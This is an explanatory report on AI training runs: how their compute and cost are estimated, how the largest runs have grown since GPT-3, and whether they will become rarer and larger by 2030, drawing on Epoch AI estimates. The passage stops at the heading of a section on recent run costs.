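# Whether the largest AI training runs will become rarer and larger as their cost reaches tens of billions of dollars

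## What a training run is, and what "rarer and larger" could mean

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consist mostly of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. A training run is one continuous job, on one set of chips, that adjusts the parameters. Researchers call the amount of arithmetic in a run its training compute, or simply compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field's use of computing power, estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

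If growth continues at that pace, a single run will need gigawatts of electricity and a chip cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Developers could respond by waiting longer between the largest runs and making each one far bigger than the last. They could also wait longer without larger increases in size, or give up on the single giant run and keep extending the models they already have. The outcome depends on how long a run can usefully last, how fast builders can get sites running, who pays, and how much of an old model a developer can reuse.

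### From raw data to a released model

Developers first gather text, images and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a standard form. Pretraining follows and is usually the longest stage. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, then the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Enough repetitions over an immense body of text produce a base model, which can continue almost any passage but follows instructions poorly.

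Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples that people have written or graded, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the software reinforces whatever led to a good result. The stages overlap in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and they draw on different resources. Pretraining relies mostly on compute and data, while data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning rely on human labour.

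A final run is the pretraining and post-training that produce a named model. Before it, developers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of final runs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, as a share of the spending that both disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs accounted for an estimated 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's.

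Three companies are a small sample. The figures also measure spending, not computation, and final runs' share of computation may be somewhat higher because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, a developer in OpenAI's position in 2024 (about $500 million on final runs out of $5 billion) could in principle have done a run several times larger without renting more chips. To do so, it would have had to give up experiments that its researchers use to decide which large run is worth doing.

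### Counting compute, chips and power

Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute in regulation, recommends counting the large pretraining run and excluding fine-tuning, partly because that fits the scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute.

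Developers often do not publish how much compute a training run used, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The simpler one multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice (typically 30 to 50% in large runs). Training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The other method uses the design of the model and requires no knowledge of the hardware. For a language model, compute is about six operations per parameter per fragment of training text, times the number of passes through the data. Two of the six operations are for predicting the text, and four are for calculating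 how to correct the model.

Estimates of training compute can be rough. Epoch AI gives its best estimates an error band of a factor of three in either direction, its middling ones a factor of ten, and its most speculative ones a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is in the most speculative group because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the duration. A claim that another model used twice as much compute as GPT-4 is therefore unreliable.

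Clusters contain different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, one H100 counts as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that most of the largest runs appear to use. Analysts also commonly measure clusters by electrical power. A site's IT power is what its servers and network equipment can draw. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to that, by Epoch AI's count. A one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site can draw as much power as a mid-sized city such as San Diego. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power has a capital cost of about $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works.

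Chip counts and power capacity can be roughly converted into each other. OpenAI had access to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or a little over 900,000 per gigawatt. If a developer ran a million H100-equivalents at one site for a single 90-day training run at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest single sites on Epoch AI's list were approaching that scale in 2026. Such a run would have twelve times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was still the largest known training run when Epoch AI summarised its findings in mid-2026.

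No developer has all its chips free for a record training run, meaning one that uses more compute than any before it, because the same chips also serve customers. Running a finished model for users, called inference, continues for as long as people use the model, whereas a training run ends. Inference also splits into separate requests that many sites can handle independently, while the chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, which favours putting them in one place. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on developing models that year and $2.7 billion on inference.

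### Growth, gap and step

The gap is the time from one record run, or one model generation, to the next. The step is the factor by which compute rises over that gap. For a given growth rate, either one determines the other.

Let the last record run have used an amount of compute C, and let the compute of the largest feasible run grow by a factor g each year. After T years the largest feasible run is C × g^T. A developer that waits T years and then uses everything available takes a step of

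step = g^T

and, the other way round, the gap needed for a given step is T = log(step) / log(g). Fixing any two of growth, gap and step fixes the remaining one.

| Growth in the compute of the largest runs | Gap for a threefold step | Gap for a tenfold step | Gap for a hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 8 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 4x a year | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
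| 3x a year | 12 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 2x a year | 19 months | 40 months | 80 months |

At a constant growth rate, a hundredfold step takes twice as long as a tenfold one because it is two tenfold steps in a row. If growth slows from 5x to 2x a year, the wait for a tenfold step rises from under a year and a half to more than three years.

The largest training runs have grown at similar yearly rates despite very different gaps between them. GPT-3, released in May 2020, was trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 followed 34 months later, in March 2023, with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, an increase of about 67x, or 4.4x a year. Google's Gemini Ultra came only nine months after GPT-4, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is an increase of 2.5x, or 3.4x a year, though the estimates are too uncertain to be sure it was even that large. The 34-month gap was between OpenAI's own models, and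 other developers, including Google, trained record models during it. Gaps are shorter across the whole field than for any one developer, so an argument about "rarer" runs should make clear which it means.

### Three futures that are easy to confuse

The baseline is a developer that makes a record run every 17 months while compute grows 5x a year, so each run uses about ten times as much compute as the last.

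In one possible future, growth continues but the developer skips a record run and makes its next one 34 months after its last, at a hundred times the size. This is the strict meaning of "rarer and larger". It requires chips and power to keep accumulating at the old rate while no one uses them for a record run, which is possible because experiments and inference can use them in the meantime.

In the slowdown, growth itself falls, say to 2x a year, so a tenfold step takes 40 months. A developer determined to release a new generation every two years gets a fourfold step. Runs are rarer here too, and each still costs more than the one before. But they are larger only in the sense that any record run is larger than the last, so "larger" is informative only when it refers to the size of the step.

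The remaining possibility is small increments, with shorter gaps between models and smaller steps in compute. Compute may still grow 5x a year, but the developer either trains and releases a model every six months, which makes each step about 2.2x, or keeps updating one base model instead of training from scratch. The year 2025 was a partial example. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose that year from about 5% to about 25%, and attributes this and similar gains largely to something other than larger training runs. The improvement was clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. These gains show that a capability step, a rise in measured ability, does not need an equally large step in compute, at least for a while and on that kind of task.

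For most of a long gap between record training runs, outsiders can't tell whether developers are waiting to do a larger run or growth has slowed, because no record appears in either case. The size of the next record run shows which happened. If it comes 34 months after the last one and is a hundred times larger, growth continued at its earlier rate and developers waited. If it is about seven times larger, growth had fallen to 2x a year. A claim in month 20 that scaling has stopped, or that a giant run must be coming, needs other evidence, such as what builders are constructing.

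Small increments also make a record run hard to define. Epoch AI's database includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the total for a model built on it, but records fine-tuning separately. A long series of updates might therefore never appear as a record run, however much compute it used in total. Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", can also leave compute uncounted, because policies usually count only the student's run, as Epoch AI points out. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

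### Two senses of "rarer"

So far "rarer" has meant a longer gap between record runs, but people also use the word to mean that fewer developers can make one. Either can happen without the other. Two rich developers that alternate could keep the gaps short, and twenty could leave a long gap if they all waited for the same new generation of chips.

The number of developers that can train models at the largest scale depends on how concentrated compute is. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, measure concentration as the largest run's share of the compute used to train all models released in a year. A share of 50% leaves room for at most two developers at that scale that year, while 5% leaves room in theory for twenty. The share has shown no steady trend. GPT-3 used 46% of the known total in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. For their forecast, Kumar and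 Manning assumed that more developers would reach the largest scale, based on newcomers such as xAI and Mistral.

Rising costs count against that assumption. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the amortised cost of the largest runs, which includes only the part of the chips' value that each run uses up, had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. But a few laboratories do not yet have a monopoly on chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

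Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes three scenarios for 2030. In the cautious one, investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, only one or two developers can sustain even that, and three models a year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The middle scenario has a $200 billion cluster and 11 such models, and the most expansive has a $1 trillion cluster and 56. These counts are assumptions of the projection, not results. Across the scenarios, higher spending on the largest cluster goes with more developers near the top. None combines an enormous cluster with only a few developers, which is what many people have in mind when they expect runs to become rarer and larger.

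Training runs could become rarer in either sense while the total number of large models keeps growing. If the largest run grows 5x a year, today's record run will be a tenth the size of the record in 17 months, and will then drop out of a count of models within a factor of ten of the largest. It will still count toward the total above a fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and cheaper chips bring more developers over that threshold each year. Kumar and Manning forecast a steady 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run up to 2028, while the running total above 10²⁶ FLOP reaches between 45 and 148 by the end of that year. Epoch AI's middle scenario passes 200 such models by 2030. Its cautious scenario, in which spending on the largest cluster stops growing and only one or two developers remain at the top, ends with 61.

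## How fast the largest runs have grown, and where the trend points for 2030

The largest known training run used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 (GPT-3) and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 (Grok 4). This is roughly a 1,700-fold increase, or 4.3x a year.

### Record runs since GPT-3

The table lists the main record runs by release date, because developers rarely publish the dates of the runs themselves.

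| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated FLOP | Gap since last record | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | | |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | near the trend line | 17 months | |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | near the trend line | 6 months | |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 11 months | 67x since GPT-3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 9 months | 2.5x |
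| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 14 months | 9x |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 months | 1.1x |

The "trend line" is Epoch AI's extrapolation from GPT-3. The table omits Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022 in Kumar and Manning's count, because it was PaLM with further training on technical text.

The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for 102 days, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to average a little under 30% of their peak speed, which is about the bottom of the usual range. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

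Estimates of this kind are far too imprecise to establish a 1.1x increase. The better reason to think that Grok 4 took more compute is xAI's statement, reported in Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, that it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. At least part of the increase therefore came in post-training.

### Where public estimates stop

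xAI holds the last two records partly because it talks about its chips. Most of its competitors don't. Epoch AI compiled a list in mid-2025 of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found 33, plus 22 more that it could not confidently place below the line. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 are on the list without a figure, as are Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI included them because their test results, and the hardware their developers had, made a smaller run unlikely.

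When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the size of the model, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the unknown model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so the curves include only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

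Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute is known, estimating each model's compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the actual figure was 1 × 10²⁴, and the estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low. The published compute figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus depend on this method.

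Estimating training compute from benchmark scores does not work for reasoning models such as o1, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This extra computing during use raises their scores, so a high score no longer indicates a large training run. Most leading models since 2025 are of this type. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Epoch AI could say only that training probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

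Epoch AI's model database covered more than 3,700 models when it was updated on 24 November 2026, and no finding listed that month in its *AI scaling* describes a run larger than Grok 4. The public record of the largest runs therefore effectively ends in the summer of 2025, though someone has quite possibly trained a larger model.

The best candidate for a run larger than Grok 4's is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives the same number of chips and a duration of 90 to 120 days, but no source for the duration. A Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so at 30 to 50% utilisation the run would have taken between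 1.2 and 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or two to five times as much as Grok 4. This calculation relies on press reports and assumes that all the chips worked on the run for the whole period. It is much less reliable than the estimate for GPT-4, which is itself poor.

### How Epoch AI fits the trend

To measure growth, Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the yearly growth factor, which depends on which models are included, and Epoch AI has tried several selections. "Notable" models in the table below are those that set a record on a recognised test, received more than a thousand citations, were widely used or were historically important.

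| Models in the fit | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
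| Largest language models, 2026 estimate | since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were DeepMind's Go-playing programs, and most of their compute went into simulating games. Leaving them out is defensible, since they have little in common with modern language models, but it raises the estimated recent growth rate by almost a full point. Differences in the annual rate compound, so five years of growth at 3.3x a year multiplies compute by about 390, while five years at 5x multiplies it by about 3,100.

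Epoch AI also found that growth in the computing power used to train the largest models slowed around 2018. It tentatively suggests that early researchers were using far less computing power than they could get, so they could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Language models were still behind the largest runs then, and caught up around mid-2020 with GPT-3. The computing power used to train language models grew by an average of 9.5x a year between 2017 and 2024.

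This helps explain why Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the compute of the five largest language models growing about 10,000-fold since 2020. The record runs grew only 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Dividing Grok 4's compute by 10,000 gives 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's, so the fitted line evidently starts well below GPT-3.

Epoch AI tested the trend by extrapolating from GPT-3. Growth of 4x to 5x a year implies a largest run of 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023. GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) and Gemini Ultra (5 × 10²⁵) fall inside those ranges. This is only limited support for the trend, because both models were in the data used to estimate the 4x to 5x rate. Epoch AI noted that someone using only the data available before GPT-3 would have estimated anything from about 3x to 7x a year.

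Models released since then are a fairer test. The same extrapolation gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 is inside that range too. For September 2026 it gives 1.8 to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The rough estimate for Astra extends from inside the lower end of that range to below it. If Astra was the largest run at that date, growth had slowed to the bottom of Epoch AI's range or just below it.

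### Have the gaps lengthened?

The six gaps between record runs in the table are 17, 6, 11, 9, 14 and 5 months. They average about ten months and have not tended to grow. The current gap is 14 months if Astra set a record, or more than 16 months so far if no run has beaten Grok 4. Two of the earlier gaps, at 17 and 14 months, were about as long.

Longer gaps between record runs may come with larger increases in training compute. Grok 3 came 14 months after the previous record and used nine times as much compute. Gemini Ultra came after nine months and used 2.5 times as much, and Grok 4 came after five months and used barely more. This pattern would make sense if computing capacity grows steadily and developers use whatever has accumulated. But the evidence is only three pairs of rough estimates, and the runs were by different companies with different amounts of money.

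A shortage of hardware at the largest sites probably doesn't explain the current wait for a new record. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Three months at that rate comes to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so one site had enough capacity for a new record, though its owner may have needed it for other things.

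The trend for a single developer is different, and only OpenAI has a long enough series of models to show it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes each GPT release before GPT-5 as roughly a hundred times larger than the last. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining in 2025, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a hundredfold step every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he called unrealistic. A hundredfold step every three years, or about 5x a year, might be feasible.

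OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as powerful, so a run a hundred times larger would need around 800,000 H100s to finish in the same time. You's estimate was that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025, most of them already in use for customers and experiments. He put the minimum for a 10²⁷ FLOP run at 200,000 chips, and such a run would probably have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

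If the press figures for Astra are right, it used between 60 and 130 times the compute of GPT-4 and came 42 months later. GPT-4 used 67 times the compute of GPT-3 and came 34 months after it. A hundredfold increase would take about 37 months at the earlier pace and between 40 and 48 months at the later one. So the time between OpenAI's generations may have grown somewhat without the increase in compute per generation shrinking. This comparison ignores the models that OpenAI released between GPT-4 and Astra, whose compute is unknown. If one of them was already close to Astra's size, OpenAI reached that scale in less than 42 months.

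In 2025, You also predicted that nobody would do a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. The Astra calculation includes post-training, so it doesn't settle whether he was right, but it suggests the largest runs reached that order of magnitude about when he expected or a little sooner.

### Projections of run size

Epoch AI's main early projection, the 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. The report considered limits from electric power, chip production, the supply of training data, and latency, which is the time signals take to travel between chips. Latency matters because many training steps must happen one after another, and adding chips does not shorten them.

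Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. It finds no single obstacle that would stop the trend before then. The most serious risks it identifies are a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how AI gets built, for example because AI systems start to do much of the research.

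The two projections are closer than they look. If "leading models" means Grok 4, 1,000 times their compute is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If it means more typical mid-2025 models, which used around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total is 2 × 10²⁹, the same as the earlier figure.

A third projection comes from the model counts that Epoch AI published in May 2025. Its middle scenario assumes that the compute of the largest run keeps growing by 4.6x a year up to 2030. Epoch originally assumed more spending, but lowered it after finding that all the projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of power.

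The table converts each projection into gaps and steps. It starts from Grok 4 in mid-2025 and runs for five years.

| Projection | Largest run, mid-2030 | Growth a year | Gap for a tenfold step | Gap for a hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3.3x | 23 months | 46 months |
| *AI in 2030* | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4.0x | 20 months | 40 months |
| Middle scenario, 2025 | 1 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 4.6x | 18 months | 36 months |

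None of these projections implies that runs have to become much rarer. Under any of them, a leading developer could make its largest run ten times larger about every year and a half to two years. That allows two or three tenfold increases by 2030, or one hundredfold increase and a smaller one.

The near-term evidence is roughly consistent with these extrapolations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next training run after Astra to use 400,000 chips, according to Infobae, which estimates the power at about 1.2 gigawatts. If the chips were the same kind and the run lasted as long, it would use four times as much compute as Astra. At 5x growth a year, a fourfold increase takes about ten months, but Huang gave no date. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate is about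 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is near the lower end of the 1.1 to 6 × 10²⁸ that the extrapolation from GPT-3 gives for the same date.

Keeping up with the trend gets harder after that. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 32 million H100-equivalents, and a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 80 million. The largest known data centre in November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had 1.5 million. Longer runs would need fewer chips, and training across several sites would reduce the number needed at each. *AI in 2030* forecasts that developers will spread large jobs over multiple data centres.

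The world's total supply of chips is a limit that is harder to overcome. *AI in 2030* estimates that a record run in 2025 occupied about 2.5% of all installed AI computing capacity while it lasted, and that installed capacity will grow 2.3x a year. If runs grow 4x a year and don't get longer, their share of that capacity will grow 1.74x a year, and by 2030 one run would occupy 40% of it. If runs grow 4.6x a year, one would occupy 80%. Epoch AI's more recent data shows the computing power of newly sold chips growing 2.5x a year, which would reduce the 40% to about 26%.

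Epoch AI treats the starting share of 2.5% as good news because it leaves room for runs to grow faster than the supply of chips. They can do so for a few years, but the larger a run's share, the more inference and other developers' experiments it displaces. Chip supply also limits how fast laboratories can grow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they have a much larger share.

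If record runs then grew only as fast as chip sales do now, at 2.5x a year, a tenfold increase would take 30 months and a hundredfold increase five years. Growth could plausibly slow this much in the early 2030s even if the projections for 2030 are right. The slowdown would come sooner if construction times limit growth, as Epoch AI forecasts.

Spending could also level off sooner, as it does in the cautious scenario of the model-count report. After that, runs of the same length would grow only as computing got cheaper. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. At that rate, runs would take almost three years to grow threefold and almost six to grow tenfold.

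### Why counts of models give opposite impressions

Regulators often set a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and want to know how many models will exceed it. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's middle scenario has about 10 notable models above that level at the start of 2026, around 30 a year later, and 235 by 2030. The forecast for the start of 2027 ranges from 10 in the cautious scenario to 80 in the most expansive.

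When models are counted by their compute relative to the largest run at the time, their number changes little. Since 2010, a median of three notable models a year have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Kumar and Manning forecast a flat count up to 2028, and in Epoch AI's middle scenario the count grows by only 11% a year.

Epoch AI uses the same method to count models above a fixed threshold and models close in size to the largest run. It found that models were spread out below the largest run in much the same pattern from 2010 to 2024, with a few near the top and many far below. Its projection keeps that pattern, adjusts how many models are near the top, and shifts all the sizes upwards as the largest run grows. A count relative to the largest run therefore always covers the same small part of the distribution, while a fixed threshold soon falls among sizes where models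 are much more common.

In the middle scenario, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have a ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest run by 2030. The same fraction of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of what GPT-3 used. The existence of two hundred such models would be some evidence of how cheap that much compute had become, but almost no evidence of how often anyone does a record run.

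The forecasts for a fixed threshold probably undercount models. They cover only notable, publicly known models, and in 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. The forecasts also count only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, count as one model.

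## What a single run costs, and when that reaches tens of billions of dollars

A "ten-billion-dollar training run" may refer to any of three costs. The amortised cost covers the electricity and the part of the chips' value that the final run uses up. The capital cost is the full price of the cluster, which still has years of useful life when the run ends. Development compute is everything a developer spends on computation to create models, including experiments and models it never releases.

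These prices differ widely for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million for the final run, a purchase price of $800 million for the hardware, and an amortised hardware cost of $90 million over the model's whole development. Pay for researchers and engineers is extra. In the four models they examined most closely, computing hardware made up 47 to 65% of development costs, so $90 million of hardware implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million, as Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. That fits the estimate for total development better than the estimate for the final run, though his remark was too vague to be sure what it covered.

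### Why a run costs a fraction of its cluster

Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues assume that computing power per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%, which means a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. The cost of a run is the value its chips lose during the run.

Hardware depreciation and electricity roughly account for GPT-4's $40 million training cost. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 after a reported 90 to 100 days, so training began about a year and three quarters after the assumed delivery date. By then, hardware bought for $800 million was worth about $455 million. It lost a little over 8% of that value, or $38 million, during the run, and electricity accounts for most of the rest of the cost.

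The depreciation rate affects the estimated cost less than one might expect, because a faster rate means that the run uses up a larger share of the chips' value but starts with chips that are worth less. Cottier and colleagues found that the average cost fell by 15% at a rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude and rose by 10% at 0.18. An extreme rate of 0.3 raised it by 30%.

The capital cost matters to whoever has to find the money before training starts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. At Infobae's figure of 1.2 gigawatts for 400,000 chips, the 100,000 chips that reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra would need about 0.3 gigawatts, which suggests a cluster worth around $11 billion. The 400,000-chip run that Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects next would need a cluster worth about $46 billion. Measured by capital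 cost, runs are about to reach tens of billions of dollars, if they haven't already.

### From FLOP to dollars

To estimate the price of a run from its compute, one works out how many hours of chip time it took and multiplies by the price of an hour:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections.

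Grok 4's training run used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At its 8-bit peak speed and 28.5% utilisation, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so the run took about 246 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that comes to between $370 million and $740 million.

Estimates of a run's cost depend heavily on the number format and the kind of training. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is half its speed in 8-bit, so using the wrong figure puts the cost off by a factor of two. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining, but much less for reinforcement learning, because the model spends most of that stage generating attempts at tasks, and generating text uses chips less efficiently. They give a range of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. Depending on which is right, an operation in reinforcement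 learning costs somewhere between two and seven times as much as one in pretraining. If developers keep moving compute into reinforcement learning, the price of a run will rise faster than its FLOP count.

This formula uses an hourly rental price, which includes the owner's building, power and profit. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give costs about twice as high, on average, as their amortised method. They prefer the amortised figure for the largest developers, which mostly own their chips or have private contracts at below public rates.

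### The trend up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues started with 276 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that had estimates of training compute. They kept the 45 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models at release. They estimated the cost of each from its hardware, its chip-hours and a collection of 142 historical prices, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time.

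| What they measured | Growth a year | 95% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4x | 2.0x to 3.1x | 45 |
| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 2.9x | 2.3x to 3.8x | 23 |
| Rental price of the chip-hours | 2.6x | 2.1x to 3.2x | 40 |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 2.5x | 2.0x to 3.0x | 40 |

Google has never sold its own chips, called TPUs, so their cost has to be estimated from guesses about manufacturing and from the prices of similar Nvidia chips. Google also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, which helps explain why Gemini Ultra, at $30 million, came out cheaper than GPT-4 despite using more compute.

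On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between them 17% and energy 9%. These figures exclude staff. Over the whole development of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of the total cost and energy only 2 to 6%. Electricity is therefore a small part of the cost, even though power supply may limit the size of a cluster.

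The cost estimates for single models are much less reliable than the trend. Cottier and colleagues consider them accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia's chips, and a factor of five for Google's. They could check their estimates against published costs for only two models. For OPT-175B, the developers' own log implies $1.98 million, while the amortised method gives $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million. For BLOOM, which a large academic collaboration trained, the best reading of the published budget is $1.2 million, which falls between the two methods' estimates. If the amortised method underestimates the costs of the largest models as it did for OPT-175B, their real costs are higher and will reach any given threshold sooner.

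Cottier and colleagues expected the cost of the largest run, growing 2.4x a year, to exceed $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a further tenfold increase takes log(10) / log(2.4), or 2.6 years, so $1 billion at the start of 2027 becomes $10 billion in the second half of 2029 and $20 billion in mid-2030. These dates are sensitive to the growth rate, which has an interval of 2.0x to 3.1x a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the cost reaches $10 billion early in 2028 at 3.1x and in 2031 at 2.0x.

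### What runs have cost since

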